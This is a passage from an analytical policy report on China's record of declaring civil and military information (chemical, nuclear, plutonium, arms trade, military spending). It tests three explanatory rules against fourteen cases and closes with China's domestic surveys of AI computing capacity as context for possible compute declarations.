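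The report does identify one facility that the agency picked, the demonstration gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay in Shandong province, which entered commercial operation in December 2023. Because the design was new, China and the agency worked out together how to safeguard it. The heavy water reactor is probably at Qinshan in Zhejiang province, where China has two Canadian-origin reactors, according to *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings* (Kobayashi, 2025), a study for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan.

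The 30 facilities fall well short of China's whole civil nuclear industry. The same ministry report counts 59 power reactors in operation at the end of 2025. Even if all 30 facilities were power reactors, the list would cover only about half of the 59, unless China counts several reactors on one site as a single facility.

The gap is easier to see in enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, material for weapons. China says it has submitted one such plant for safeguards. *China to operate two more large enrichment plants* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation operates three large enrichment sites, at Lanzhou, Hanzhong and Emeishan. The company began building two more plants in late 2024, and both could start up as early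 as late 2026. If China's list includes only one enrichment plant, at least two of the three sites are outside safeguards.

Some of this capacity may not be civil. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's country profile *China* describes the country's enrichment and reprocessing plants as a mixture of civil and dual-use. The agency also may not want a much longer list, since each extra site takes up inspectors' time. Still, under the civil-military rule, China would list nearly all its civil plants, and its safeguards list is far from complete.

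### Nuclear trade and foreign suppliers

An additional protocol supplements a safeguards agreement and gives the IAEA information that the original agreement does not. China signed one in December 1998, and it came into force in March 2002. China says it was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring one into force.

China's protocol covers its nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons. This information helps the agency check those states. For example, if China reports exporting reactor equipment to a country that has not reported receiving it, inspectors know to ask that country about it.

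The protocol provides much less information about China itself, because it leaves out nuclear work that China does alone and China's dealings with other nuclear-weapon states. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists China's acceptance of an additional protocol as "partial".

The exclusion of nuclear-weapon states matters because Russia supplies the fuel for China's most controversial civil reactors, the two CFR-600 fast reactors at Xiapu in Fujian province. *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 2018 agreement for Russia to supply fuel for the reactors' whole working lives. A contract signed in January 2019 covers highly enriched uranium (HEU) fuel for the first seven years. These arrangements are generally understood to apply to the first reactor. An industry source says that the second also runs on Russian fuel, but there has been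 no public report of a delivery.

Foreign suppliers can restrict what China does with a plant even when China reports nothing about it. According to Kobayashi, China stated in its 1988 agreement with the IAEA that it would use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes. He thinks that taking plutonium for weapons from the fast reactors or the Canadian-designed reactors at Qinshan would probably be a grave violation. Zhang notes that China cannot use the fast reactors' output for military purposes because they rely on Russian fuel and technology. But these conditions do not show how much plutonium the reactors make, and a supplier has to be willing to enforce them.

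The nuclear record therefore gives only limited support to the "foreign-linked" part of the claim. China has accepted a binding duty to report dealings with a large group of foreign countries, but the claim about computing concerns foreign-linked data centres inside China. The closest nuclear equivalent is a plant in China built or fuelled from abroad, and the protocol does not require China to report everything about such a plant. The obligation rule also explains the reporting China does under the protocol, since the protocol is binding.

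### The civil plutonium reports

Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. It stays mixed with highly radioactive waste in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant cuts up the fuel, dissolves it in hot nitric acid and separates the plutonium. The separated plutonium can then go into new reactor fuel or, if it is of the right quality, into weapons, so other governments closely watch stocks of it.

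In December 1997 nine states, including China, told the IAEA that they would follow common guidelines for managing civil plutonium (INFCIRC/549). The guidelines call for yearly figures on civil holdings. They are a political commitment rather than a treaty duty, although Kobayashi writes in *Satellite Image Analysis* (2026) that they "required" these reports.

China reported fairly reliably, though sometimes late. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*, the agency's list of filings, shows a Chinese plutonium figure for the end of every year from 1999 to 2016. China sent some figures in batches, such as those for the end of 2008 and 2009, which it sent together in December 2010. Its reports covered only unirradiated plutonium, which is mainly separated plutonium that has not yet been put in a reactor, while Japan and the United States also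 estimated the plutonium in their spent fuel.

China's last report, dated 18 September 2017, listed holdings of 40.9 kg at the end of 2016. In the covering note, which the agency published as *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), China's mission in Vienna described the figures as part of "China's commitment under the Guidelines".

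As of 2 March 2026, China had filed no reports for 2017 to 2024, according to *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), a survey by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts. Kobayashi wrote in July 2026 that the reports were still suspended, and nothing published since suggests they have resumed. The other eight states have continued to report, although the United States skipped 2023.

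### What China was building

When China stopped reporting, it was building an industry that would separate far more plutonium than it had ever declared. It already had a pilot reprocessing plant at Jiuquan in Gansu province, which opened around 2010 and worked badly for years. It was also building a much larger one at nearby Jinta, and others followed. The table below gives the main projects, with dates from Zhang's 2026 articles on the fast reactors and *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*.

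| Facility | Construction began | Probable status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First large reprocessing plant | 2015 | Running since mid-2025 or earlier |
| First fast reactor | 2017 | Running; trial operation began in mid-2023 |
| Plant for plutonium fuel | 2018 | Complete; unclear whether it is running |
| Second large reprocessing plant | Late 2019 | Complete, according to Zhang |
| Second fast reactor | December 2020 | In trial operation since the autumn |
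| Third large reprocessing plant | 2023 | Under construction |

Most of this information comes from satellite images, purchasing documents and unofficial Chinese sources, because the government has announced very little. At Jinta, a gas-fired plant makes the steam that reprocessing needs. Zhang found light plumes above its six chimneys in an image from November 2024 and much clearer ones in January 2026. Plumes are hard to see in warm weather, so their absence at other times is only weak evidence that the gas-fired plant was idle. Zhang also relies on Chinese accounts that the reprocessing plant was working by mid-2025. Kobayashi agrees that the reprocessing plant has probably started, but does not expect the second one to open until the early 2030s.

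The evidence that the second fast reactor is operating is less direct. Thermal images from October 2026 are consistent with this, but both reactors discharge cooling water through the same outlet, so warm water there could come from the first reactor alone.

Outsiders can estimate China's civil plutonium stock from the capacity of its plants. The pilot plant can separate about 500 kg of plutonium a year. According to a conference report that Zhang cites, it reached that rate in 2017, which would give China between 4 and 5 tonnes by 2026, roughly a hundred times its last declared figure. Kobayashi thinks the plant began running stably only in about 2019, which would give around 3.5 tonnes. Neither estimate includes output from the first large plant, which would add about 2 tonnes a year at full capacity.

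China has no obvious use for so much plutonium yet. Zhang estimated in May 2026 that the second fast reactor would need about 1 tonne a year, half of what the first large plant can separate, if it ran on Chinese plutonium fuel. If the reactor has started on Russian uranium fuel instead, as his later article reports, it needs no plutonium for now and the stock will grow faster.

### Why the reports stopped

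China has given no clear reason for stopping. Its April 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members includes a long section on peaceful nuclear energy, with details of gas-cooled reactors, small reactors and fusion experiments. The report does not mention the two fast reactors, the reprocessing plants or China's separation of plutonium.

An administrative lapse could explain a late report, as it may have in 2008, but not eight missing ones, especially since Japan has publicly asked China to resume reporting. Embarrassment is also a weak explanation. The 40.9 kg figure was less than a tenth of what the pilot plant was designed to separate in one year, so the plant's poor performance had been visible in the reports for some time. China published them anyway and stopped around the time the plant began to work.

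The US Defense Department asserts that China intends to use its new reactors and reprocessing plants to make warhead material in the near term, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, an annual survey by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists. China insists that the fast reactors are purely civil.

The argument that China's two fast reactors have a military purpose is that China is short of plutonium for weapons. China is thought to have stopped making it by about 1990, and its remaining military stock is about 3 tonnes. Kobayashi estimates that a warhead takes 3 to 4 kg, so this stock would be enough for roughly 750 to 1,000 warheads. The Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, and Kristensen and colleagues conclude that China would need new material to go far beyond that number. By some estimates, the reactors could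 supply more than 330 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 to 110 warheads.

But most of the plutonium that China stopped reporting is poorly suited to weapons. The pilot plant and the first two large plants handle fuel from ordinary power reactors. Only about half of the plutonium in such fuel is plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers want, and some of the rest gives off heat that can damage a warhead's components. Plutonium from a fast reactor can be more than 97 per cent plutonium-239, but China would have to reprocess fast reactor fuel to obtain it, which is technically different from reprocessing ordinary fuel. Kobayashi expects this to take considerable time, though Zhang does not rule out that the third large plant is meant for it. Some experts consider fast reactors an extremely inefficient way to make weapons material.

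In 2025 Kobayashi raised the possibility that China had already diverted civil plutonium. He noticed that estimates of its military stock had stayed at 2.9 tonnes while its arsenal grew from about 350 warheads in 2022 to 500 in 2024, which should have used up several hundred kilograms. However, the IPFM's estimate includes plutonium already in weapons as well as plutonium available for them. Moving material from a store into a warhead does not change that total, so the steady estimate is little evidence of diversion. Kobayashi also offered two innocent explanations, a delay in the data and the estimate's wide margin of error, and pointed out that diversion would badly damage China's credibility.

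China may have stopped reporting its civil plutonium to avoid giving its rivals a number. A figure of several tonnes would have exceeded its estimated military stock and prompted questions about weapons, whatever the plutonium was for. Chinese experts raise such questions about other countries' figures. In 2026 the secretary general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association cited Japan's published stock of 44.4 tonnes and said it was theoretically enough for several thousand warheads, according to 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*. No Chinese official has linked such criticism to China's own silence, so the connection is a guess.

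The reason therefore remains uncertain, but the end of the reports is a problem for the civil-military rule whatever the motive. China calls this plutonium civil and declared it for years, but no longer reports it. Arguing that the plutonium has become effectively military would mean relabelling it after the fact.

### Warheads and military material

China does not publish how many warheads it has or how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium is in its weapons programme. By contrast, the United States declassified a count of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

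Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads. The US Defense Department said that the total "remained in the low 600s through 2024". SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, also publishes estimates, but these are not a separate check because its tables summarise work by Kristensen and colleagues.

Even the first two estimates are not fully independent. Kristensen and colleagues estimate the total from the missiles, submarines and bombers they can observe. They reach more than 600 only by assuming that as many as 160 warheads are for China's new missile silos. Without those, their count would be closer to 460. They accept the higher number because they assume China has made warheads for missiles it is still deploying.

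American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Defense Department estimated the number in the low 200s. To reach the current forecast of more than 1,000 by 2030, China would have to add between 75 and 95 a year from the start of 2026. SIPRI estimates that it added about 20 in 2025.

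Estimates of military material are rougher still. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates China's military plutonium at about 3 tonnes, and the panel has estimated its military HEU at about 14 tonnes. The plutonium figure is based on the size of two closed production sites and the number of years they ran. Its margin of error is 0.6 tonnes either way, enough plutonium for about 170 warheads.

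The April 2026 report describes China's nuclear policy at length. It repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and says that the Central Military Commission controls these weapons. It names five missiles that China showed at a parade in September 2025, and says that China notified Russia, the United States and others before a long-range missile test in 2024. But it does not say how many missiles of any type China has, how much nuclear material it has made or where it makes warheads now. The report cites the November 2025 white paper as further proof of openness because it sets out China's strategy and policies. But in July 2026 Kristensen and colleagues wrote that China had still never publicly disclosed the size of its arsenal, and that the government had barely acknowledged its three new fields of missile silos.

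China is more willing to talk about military sites it no longer uses. The April report says China has closed weapons research and production facilities in Chongqing, Qinghai and elsewhere. In March 2026, China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to see one of them, the unfinished 816 nuclear facility in Chongqing, which it presented as evidence of restraint. These disclosures are a small exception to the civil-military rule on past programmes, though China chose what to show and gave no production figures.

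China's silence on the number of its warheads does not help decide between the three rules, because each rule predicts it. The warheads are military, no treaty obliges China to state publicly how many it has, and the total would reveal its strategic strength.

### Voluntary figures and military value

The plutonium reports show that China will publish a voluntary figure for many years while the figure is small and has little bearing on its military strength. China then stopped reporting without having to withdraw from a treaty or give notice, and the other states could do little except ask it to start again. Several years of punctual voluntary reports on AI computing would therefore be weak evidence that China would keep filing once the totals mattered to its armed forces.

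China still files its yearly biological reports, which are also voluntary, so being voluntary does not by itself explain why the plutonium reports ended. One difference may be that a government can choose what descriptions to put in the biological forms, while a plutonium report gives a quantity that rivals can use to estimate how many warheads could be made. A declaration of computing capacity in PFLOPS would be more like the plutonium figure.

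Computing could be harder to declare than plutonium. Most of China's civil plutonium is poorly suited to weapons, and foreign suppliers forbid military use of some of the rest. But the army may be able to use AI chips in a commercial data centre without any conversion, so rivals would learn something about China's military potential from the first honest report, even if it covered only civil computing.

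## Is the line between civil and military, or somewhere else?

China has also sent other governments voluntary reports on its arms trade and defence spending, both plainly military subjects. It would have sent neither under the civil-military rule. Both series have gaps, which help show whether the end of the plutonium reports was typical.

### Arms sales and military spending

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. Governments can use it to report their yearly imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapons, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships. Reporting is voluntary, and no inspectors check the reports.

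China filed reports in the early years but pulled out in November 1998, as Deen (1998) reported in *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan*. The United States had begun listing its arms sales to Taiwan, which China regards as one of its provinces, and China vowed to stay out until the listing stopped. The United States reported 355 weapons exports to Taiwan for 1998, according to the Arms Control Association. *China to increase military transparency*, in China Economic Review, dates the gap from 1996, possibly because China's last report covered that year's trade.

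China announced its return in September 2007. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation* (2007) explains that China returned because "the country concerned" had stopped listing Taiwan. China had therefore stayed out for about nine years to protest over Taiwan's status. None of the three rules predicts this absence, because the figures China withheld were no more sensitive than those it filed before and after.

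China still appears to report its arms trade to the UN. It is one of the ten largest arms exporters, and Russia was the only one of the ten that did not report for 2022, according to Wezeman and Wezeman's *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*. But the Chinese government describes its reports as covering only imports and exports. The UN also invites states to report the weapons they hold and those they buy from their own factories, which would reveal more about their military strength. Of the 70 states that reported for 2022, only 12 gave their holdings and four gave their domestic purchases.

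In 2007 China also promised to give the UN "basic data" on its military spending every year. It later stopped reporting, and Wezeman and Wezeman found no Chinese report since 2021. China is missing from the lists of reports received by July in the UN's *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2024) and its 2025 report of the same title, though it may have filed late.

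The missing spending reports leave less hidden than the missing plutonium reports, because China still publishes a defence budget at home, though outsiders do not think it is complete. The official total for 2019 was about $175 billion, while outside estimates started at $200 billion, according to SIPRI (2021). For 2025, SIPRI (2026) estimates Chinese spending at $336 billion. China also says little about how it divides the money, as CSIS notes in *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*.

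### Fourteen cases

The table compares these two sets of reports with twelve other cases. One is new here, a 2009 agreement under which China and Russia notify each other when they launch ballistic missiles or space rockets. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the two governments extended it by ten years in 2020.

A case counts as strategically sensitive if a rival could learn something useful about China's present military strength from an honest declaration. The table leaves out the drug factory that made nitrogen mustard, a case that looks like an oversight, and the American complaints about toxins and fentanyl-type drugs, where it is unclear that China had to declare anything.

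| Case | Civil or military | Binding or voluntary | Inspected | Foreign party | Strategically sensitive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Civil | Binding | Yes, a sample | Trading partners | No | Declared |
| Army laboratories making Schedule 1 chemicals | Military | Binding | Yes | No | Slightly | Declared |
| Former chemical weapons programme | Military | Binding | Unclear | Possibly one recipient | No | Declared; one possible transfer disputed |
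| Chemical weapons left by Japan | Military (Japan's) | Binding | Yes | Japan | No | Declared |
| Protection against chemical weapons | Mostly military | Binding | No | No | Slightly | Declared since 2002 |
| Biological defence | Probably both | Voluntary | No | No | Slightly | Declared; contents not public |
| Alleged past biological weapons programme | Military | Voluntary | No | No | No | Disputed; withheld, by US account |
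| Civil nuclear plants | Civil, some dual-use | Voluntary choice of sites | Some | Some suppliers | Some | Partly declared |
| Nuclear trade with states without nuclear weapons | Civil | Binding | Partner's records offer a check | Yes | No | Declared |
| Civil plutonium | Civil | Voluntary | No | Some suppliers | Little at first, later yes | Declared up to 2016, then stopped |
| Warheads and military nuclear material | Military | No duty | No | No | Yes | Withheld |
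| Arms imports and exports | Military | Voluntary | No | Yes | Slightly | Declared, with a gap before 2007 |
| Military spending | Military | Voluntary | No | No | Slightly | Declared from 2007, later stopped |
| Missile launches | Military | Binding | No | Russia | Yes | Declared to Russia |

### How the three rules do

The civil-military rule fits five of the fourteen cases: chemical plants, Japan's weapons, nuclear trade, warheads, and the alleged biological programme if it existed. Biological defence is uncertain because China's reports are not public. The other eight cases go against the rule.

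Someone defending the rule could reasonably dismiss three of the eight cases. The reports on chemical protection may contain very little information, a spending total is crude, and a missile launch is an event, not a facility. In the other five, China declared something military (army laboratories, the former chemical weapons programme and the arms trade) or withheld something about its civil nuclear plants and civil plutonium. A broader definition of "military" would account for the two civil omissions, but not the three military declarations.

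The obligation rule explains both chemical exceptions, because the Chemical Weapons Convention required China to declare its army's laboratories and its former weapons programme. The rule fits nine cases in total, if a binding duty counts even without inspection.

The rule that China reports "little more" than its obligations require fits its voluntary reports poorly. China has filed biological reports for more than thirty years, supplied plutonium figures for eighteen year-ends, and reported its arms trade and military spending when it had no duty to do so. Under the rule, China could stop a voluntary report at any time, so the rule also cannot explain why the plutonium reports stopped after 2017 rather than ten years earlier.

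The sensitivity rule explains the timing, since China stopped reporting its plutonium stock when the stock was about to become large enough to interest military analysts. It also explains why China reports arms sales but not warheads. The rule fits ten cases, but that count overstates how well it works, because sensitivity is a matter of judgement and anyone judging it now already knows what China did.

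Past weapons programmes fit the sensitivity rule poorly. The rule predicts that China would declare both a chemical programme it had dismantled and a biological programme that ended decades ago, because neither reveals much about its strength today. By the American account, China declared only the chemical one. Treating embarrassment as a kind of sensitivity would explain the silence about the biological programme, but the chemical programme was embarrassing too. The launch notices to Russia also fit the rule poorly, although Russia could probably detect many of the launches anyway, and a warning reduces the risk that Russia mistakes a test for an attack.

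The obligation and sensitivity rules work better together. China declares military things it might otherwise keep quiet about when a binding treaty requires it to, and where there is no binding duty, it reports until the information becomes militarily useful to others. This combination fits most of the table, but it has two conditions where each of the original rules has one, and it was easy to construct after seeing the cases.

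No case in the table combines a binding duty, inspectors and information that would reveal a large part of China's present strategic strength. The army's chemical laboratories meet the first two conditions but work with small quantities. The missile agreement is binding and sensitive, but it involves one friendly government and no inspectors. The obligation rule predicts that China would declare in the missing case and the sensitivity rule predicts that it would not, but China's record can't show which is right.

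The column on foreign parties suggests another explanation, that China may declare some things partly because other governments could catch it if it didn't. It has declared its nuclear trade, its arms trade and the weapons Japan abandoned in China, and in each case a foreign government has its own records. But foreign involvement is not enough by itself. China has published very little about its fast reactors, even though Russia supplies fuel and technology for them.

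### How far the evidence should move the odds

Suppose each rule predicts correctly nine times in ten. The chance that China would declare its army laboratories is then 0.9 under the obligation rule and 0.1 under the civil-military rule. The declaration is therefore nine times as likely under the obligation rule, a likelihood ratio of nine.

The former chemical weapons programme gives a second ratio of nine. If the two cases are independent, the ratios multiply:

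(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 81

Together, the two cases shift the odds by a factor of 81 from the civil-military rule toward the obligation rule. Someone who first thought the civil-military rule four times as likely would now think the obligation rule about twenty times as likely.

The ratio of 81 is too high, mainly because the two cases are not independent. China accepted both duties when it ratified one treaty in 1997, and if that was a single decision, the ratio is 9.

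The error rate is also a guess, because fourteen cases, several of them ambiguous, are too few to measure how often a rule of this kind fails. If each rule is wrong three times in ten, one case gives a ratio of about 2.3 and two independent cases give about 5.4.

The result also depends on which cases the analyst counts, and the analyst chooses them already knowing the outcomes. The years in which China reported its civil plutonium could be counted as a separate case. The civil-military rule predicts those reports, since the plutonium was civil, but the obligation rule does not, since the reports were voluntary. Adding that case divides the 81 by nine. Adding the years of silence as another case multiplies the result by nine, back to 81. The 81 is therefore not a precise measurement, because splitting a row in the table can change it ninefold.

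Cases that depend on American claims should get even less weight. For the alleged biological weapons programme, the civil-military rule predicts silence and the sensitivity rule predicts a declaration. If the programme certainly existed, China's silence would favour the civil-military rule by 9 to 1. But if there is only an 80 per cent chance that it existed, there is a 20 per cent chance that China had nothing to declare and would have been silent under either rule. The probability of silence is then 0.92 under the civil-military rule (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) and 0.28 under the sensitivity rule (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2), so the ratio falls from 9 to about 3.3.

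For the two chemical cases, a ratio between 2 and 9 is easier to defend than 81. That makes the obligation rule a better guide than the civil-military rule, but a reader who already had strong reasons to favor the civil-military rule could still keep it.

### Do other nuclear powers behave differently?

A rule about China is less interesting if every nuclear power behaves the same way, so the obvious comparison is with the other four nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

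China does look unusual on past biological weapons. The United States, Britain, France and Russia have all acknowledged offensive work. This was easier for the United States and Britain, which did not have to admit breaking a treaty that took effect in 1975. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and Britain had given up its own in the 1950s.

Russia is the closer comparison, because the programme that Yeltsin acknowledged had continued after the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the United States, Russia's yearly reports still leave out the defence ministry's sites. If that account and the allegations against China are both right, both states had a breach to hide and left out military information. Fear of admitting a breach would explain this at least as well as anything peculiar to China.

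China, like France and Russia, has never published how much nuclear material it holds for weapons. The United States published a history of its plutonium production in 1996 and later released one for highly enriched uranium. Britain published its military totals in 1998, including 7.6 tonnes of plutonium.

Unlike the United States and Britain, China has never published a count of its nuclear warheads. Governments that do publish warhead numbers sometimes stop. The United States refused to release its total in 2019 and 2020, then published it again in 2021. Britain announced in 2021 that it would no longer give figures for its operational stockpile.

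Russia's record also helps with the case missing from the table. Russia does not publish the total size of its nuclear stockpile, but under New START, a treaty with the United States that took effect in 2011, it gave Washington regular counts of its deployed strategic warheads and allowed American inspectors onto its bases. So a secretive state can declare highly sensitive military information when a binding treaty requires it and a rival does the same. The arrangement was fragile, though. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

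China has refused to join talks of this kind. Its foreign ministry said in April 2026 that it would be neither fair nor realistic to ask China to negotiate with the United States and Russia at this stage, because its nuclear force is much smaller than theirs.

Large military powers often fail to file UN military spending reports. By the end of 2023, the United States had filed none since its report for 2015, and Russia had filed none since 2020. The United States filed again in April 2024 but was not on the UN's July 2025 list of reporting countries. France was on both the 2024 and 2025 lists, and Britain was on neither. A missing report matters less for the United States and Britain because both publish detailed budgets.

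The voluntary reports that governments do submit are often incomplete. The American entry in the arms register for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft, but Wezeman and Wezeman found public evidence of at least 17 more. Washington had already made those sales public, so nobody would normally accuse it of hiding them, and a gap in a Chinese filing need not mean concealment either.

China differs most clearly from other states on civil plutonium. The other eight states in that arrangement still report their civil holdings, including Russia and France, which keep their military totals secret. The line between civil and military accurately describes what these two countries publish about plutonium, as it did for China until 2017.

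### Trade, secrecy and the ministries

China's chemical declarations bring it trade benefits as well as a good reputation. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the treaty and restricts exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to them, so China, with its very large chemical industry, has a strong reason to remain a member. Members also report their imports and exports of listed chemicals, so a sale that China left out could appear in the buyer's figures.

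China uses its standing at the OPCW to argue for freer trade. In May 2023, it and 14 other members submitted a paper calling for an end to excessive restrictions on developing countries' use of chemicals, technology and equipment, according to China's State Council Information Office. China would find this argument harder to make if it had a poor record of declarations. It has no comparable commercial reason to publish its warhead numbers.

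Chinese law gives officials reasons to withhold civil as well as military information. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets about economic and social development and about science and technology, as well as defence and the armed forces. The revised law requires agencies to protect data that become secret when combined, even if the separate pieces are harmless. A figure for one civil plant could therefore be public while the national total was secret.

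The law allows agencies to give secrets to foreigners if they get official approval and the recipient agrees to confidentiality. A treaty that requires a declaration and has its own rules for protecting confidential information makes that approval easier to justify. Still, the law is broad enough to permit almost any decision. Chinese officials could use it to treat civil totals as secret, but it is not evidence that they will.

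The best explanation for a civil-military line is how the Chinese state divides authority. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, and the civil ministries answer to the State Council, China's cabinet. The commission also decides which military matters are secret. A civil official who compiles a declaration cannot simply order the armed forces to supply missing figures, and may not know that any are missing.

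Civil and military reporting are not fully separate. Twice a year, the army's chemical defence institute supplies figures for a declaration coordinated by a civil ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That ministry also oversees the agency that manages China's defence industry. The military can share information when leaders want it to, and the chemical treaty clearly lists what they must provide. The army can more easily provide nothing when a form is vague and voluntary.

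### Why China talks about intentions instead of numbers

Chinese officials and scholars say openly that a weaker nuclear power should not reveal how many weapons it has, because secrecy helps its arsenal survive. If an enemy knows that a country has 30 missiles, it can be confident after destroying 30 that none are left to fire back. If it knows only that the country has between 20 and 60, it can never be sure that it has found them all, and this uncertainty may stop it from attacking.

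Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, made this case to a Russian newspaper in 2020. He said China needed "a certain degree of ambiguity in terms of its numbers", the South China Morning Post reported. He cited American hostility and an American arsenal that he put at 6,000 warheads. An article in Beijing Review (2012), a state-run magazine, had already argued that openness helps a strong state frighten its rivals but shows a weak state's rivals what to attack.

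China offers statements of policy instead. Its foreign ministry says China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is the most practical form of transparency, and that any further disclosure by states should be voluntary, gradual and in light of their own security. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, finds the same position in the 2025 white paper, in which the government puts openness about intentions and policies first and does not accept that it should say more about its capabilities.

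Fan Jishe argued in the Hiroshima Report (2013) that people who worry about a Chinese race to nuclear parity are projecting American and Russian experience onto China. Those two countries spent decades counting each other's weapons, whereas China said it needed only enough to retaliate.

Li Bin, a Chinese nuclear expert, takes a more moderate view. Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, described greater transparency as one of the most obvious recent changes in China's nuclear policy. But Li (2016) wanted China to organise its disclosures more systematically so that nuclear talks with the United States would be more useful. One can therefore accept much of China's reasoning and still think the country discloses too little.

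The doctrine fits the sensitivity rule better than the civil-military rule. It protects information because a rival could use it, and information about a large stock of civil plutonium could be useful to a rival too. China has not said that this is why it stopped the plutonium reports. But it has applied the voluntary principle widely, and its foreign ministry says states should not develop verification methods separately from specific treaties, which is close to the obligation rule. China also says it would support an internationally verified treaty ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, but no such treaty exists.

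Critics reply that other governments cannot plan around intentions they cannot check. American nuclear policy reviews under Presidents Obama and Trump both said that China's lack of openness raised questions about its intentions, as the Washington Free Beacon notes in *China's Great Nuclear Wall*. A rival that doesn't know how many weapons China has may assume the worst and build more of its own, which could make China less safe.

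Intentions can also change before outsiders learn of it. The 2012 Beijing Review article said China would not spend heavily on enlarging its arsenal because it was concentrating on economic development. Since 2020 the estimated number of Chinese warheads has risen from the low 200s to about 620. A foreign government that relied on the article would have been badly wrong, although the article was not a formal government pledge.

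This growth also weakens the argument from vulnerability. A country with more than 600 warheads, some on submarines and mobile launchers, has less need to hide its total than a country with a few dozen missiles. Chinese officials can answer that the American arsenal is still several times larger. They also object to Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that the United States began in January 2025, which could make a small retaliatory strike easier to stop. These points have some merit, but they don't establish how many warheads China would need to feel safe enough to be open.

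Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, doubts that Chinese thinking was ever as distinctive as many people believed. Semafor reported in 2026 that he attributes the buildup largely to Beijing's belief that looking weak was encouraging the United States to be more assertive. He also writes that many of China's senior officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy. If so, a Chinese diplomat can honestly describe the country's intentions and still be wrong.

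## How much of its computing capacity does China already count and publish?

A government has to count its computing capacity before it can declare it, and Chinese officials have surveyed the country's data centres for several years. They now publish a national total every few months. At the end of September 2026 China had 2.592 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity, the official category for compute built on AI chips, up 146 per cent from a year before. Both figures come from state television, as reported in IT Home's *Digital Industry Revenue Exceeds 32 Trillion Yuan* (2026).

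Chinese officials count computing sites for their own use and publish a total. They can do both without telling foreigners where any site is or what it contains. As far as is publicly known, China has never declared its computing sites to other governments.

### Registration

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology orders regular surveys of data centres, and local authorities carry them out. In January 2024, Shanghai's industry regulator told companies to fill in forms about the data centres they were running, building or planning (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2024). The companies returned the forms by email and on stamped paper.

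A year later, the commission's *Notice on the 2024 Survey of Computing Resources* (2025) required companies to register each centre within a week on the China Compute Platform, the ministry's national online service. Both surveys applied to centres with more than 100 standard racks.

A standard rack is a cabinet of equipment that draws 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. If an AI chip and its share of the supporting equipment draw 1.25 kilowatts, a centre at the threshold could run about 200 chips. A cluster that trains a leading AI model has many thousands, so no company could leave one out as too small.

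### The 2025 census

In spring 2025 China's industry ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the country's main planning agency) and the National Data Administration ordered a national census of computing capacity. The Shanghai commission (2025) passed the order on to telecom operators, cloud companies and other firms that run computing infrastructure. These firms had to describe their sites as of midnight on 31 March 2025, including those under construction or only planned.

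Besides a total in PFLOPS, companies in the census had to give the number of chips at each site, the share of chips made in China, the share of racks in use and the amount invested. An inspector could use the chip numbers to check whether a declaration was correct. Shanghai asked about general computing, which runs on ordinary processors, and intelligent computing. It did not mention supercomputing, which Chinese officials usually treat as a third category.

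Each company was responsible for the accuracy of its own figures and could not normally change them after filing. The Shanghai commission said it would trace errors and hold companies to account, but it issued its notice on 17 April and wanted answers by 22 April, which left little time for checks. A company that rents out data-centre space might not know which chips its tenants have installed. If the company and a tenant both reported the same chips, officials could count them twice.

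The commission forbade companies to leak or sell census data to any organisation or person. The ban could be ordinary business confidentiality, but the share of Chinese-made chips would also show foreign governments how much China still depends on imported chips, which the United States restricts. The national totals officials have announced since the census do not include that share. Withholding it fits the sensitivity rule better than the civil-military rule, because the census covered commercial data centres. However, a ban on companies leaking data is weaker evidence than a government's refusal to share it.

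Shanghai's notice contains no exemption for military or classified sites, but the armed forces may not have taken part, because the commission wrote to companies and a city regulator has no authority over an army unit. A commercial data centre that rents machines to the army would have had to answer like any other, unless the national order exempted it. It is unclear whether it did.

### Automated monitoring

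A yearly survey soon goes out of date when capacity more than doubles in a year. In January 2026 the ministry ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 mainland provinces and at "key computing firms" by the end of the year, as Wang and Sun (2026) reported for state television. Provinces and firms were to join in two batches through the China Compute Platform. The ministry also wanted a system for checking data quality.

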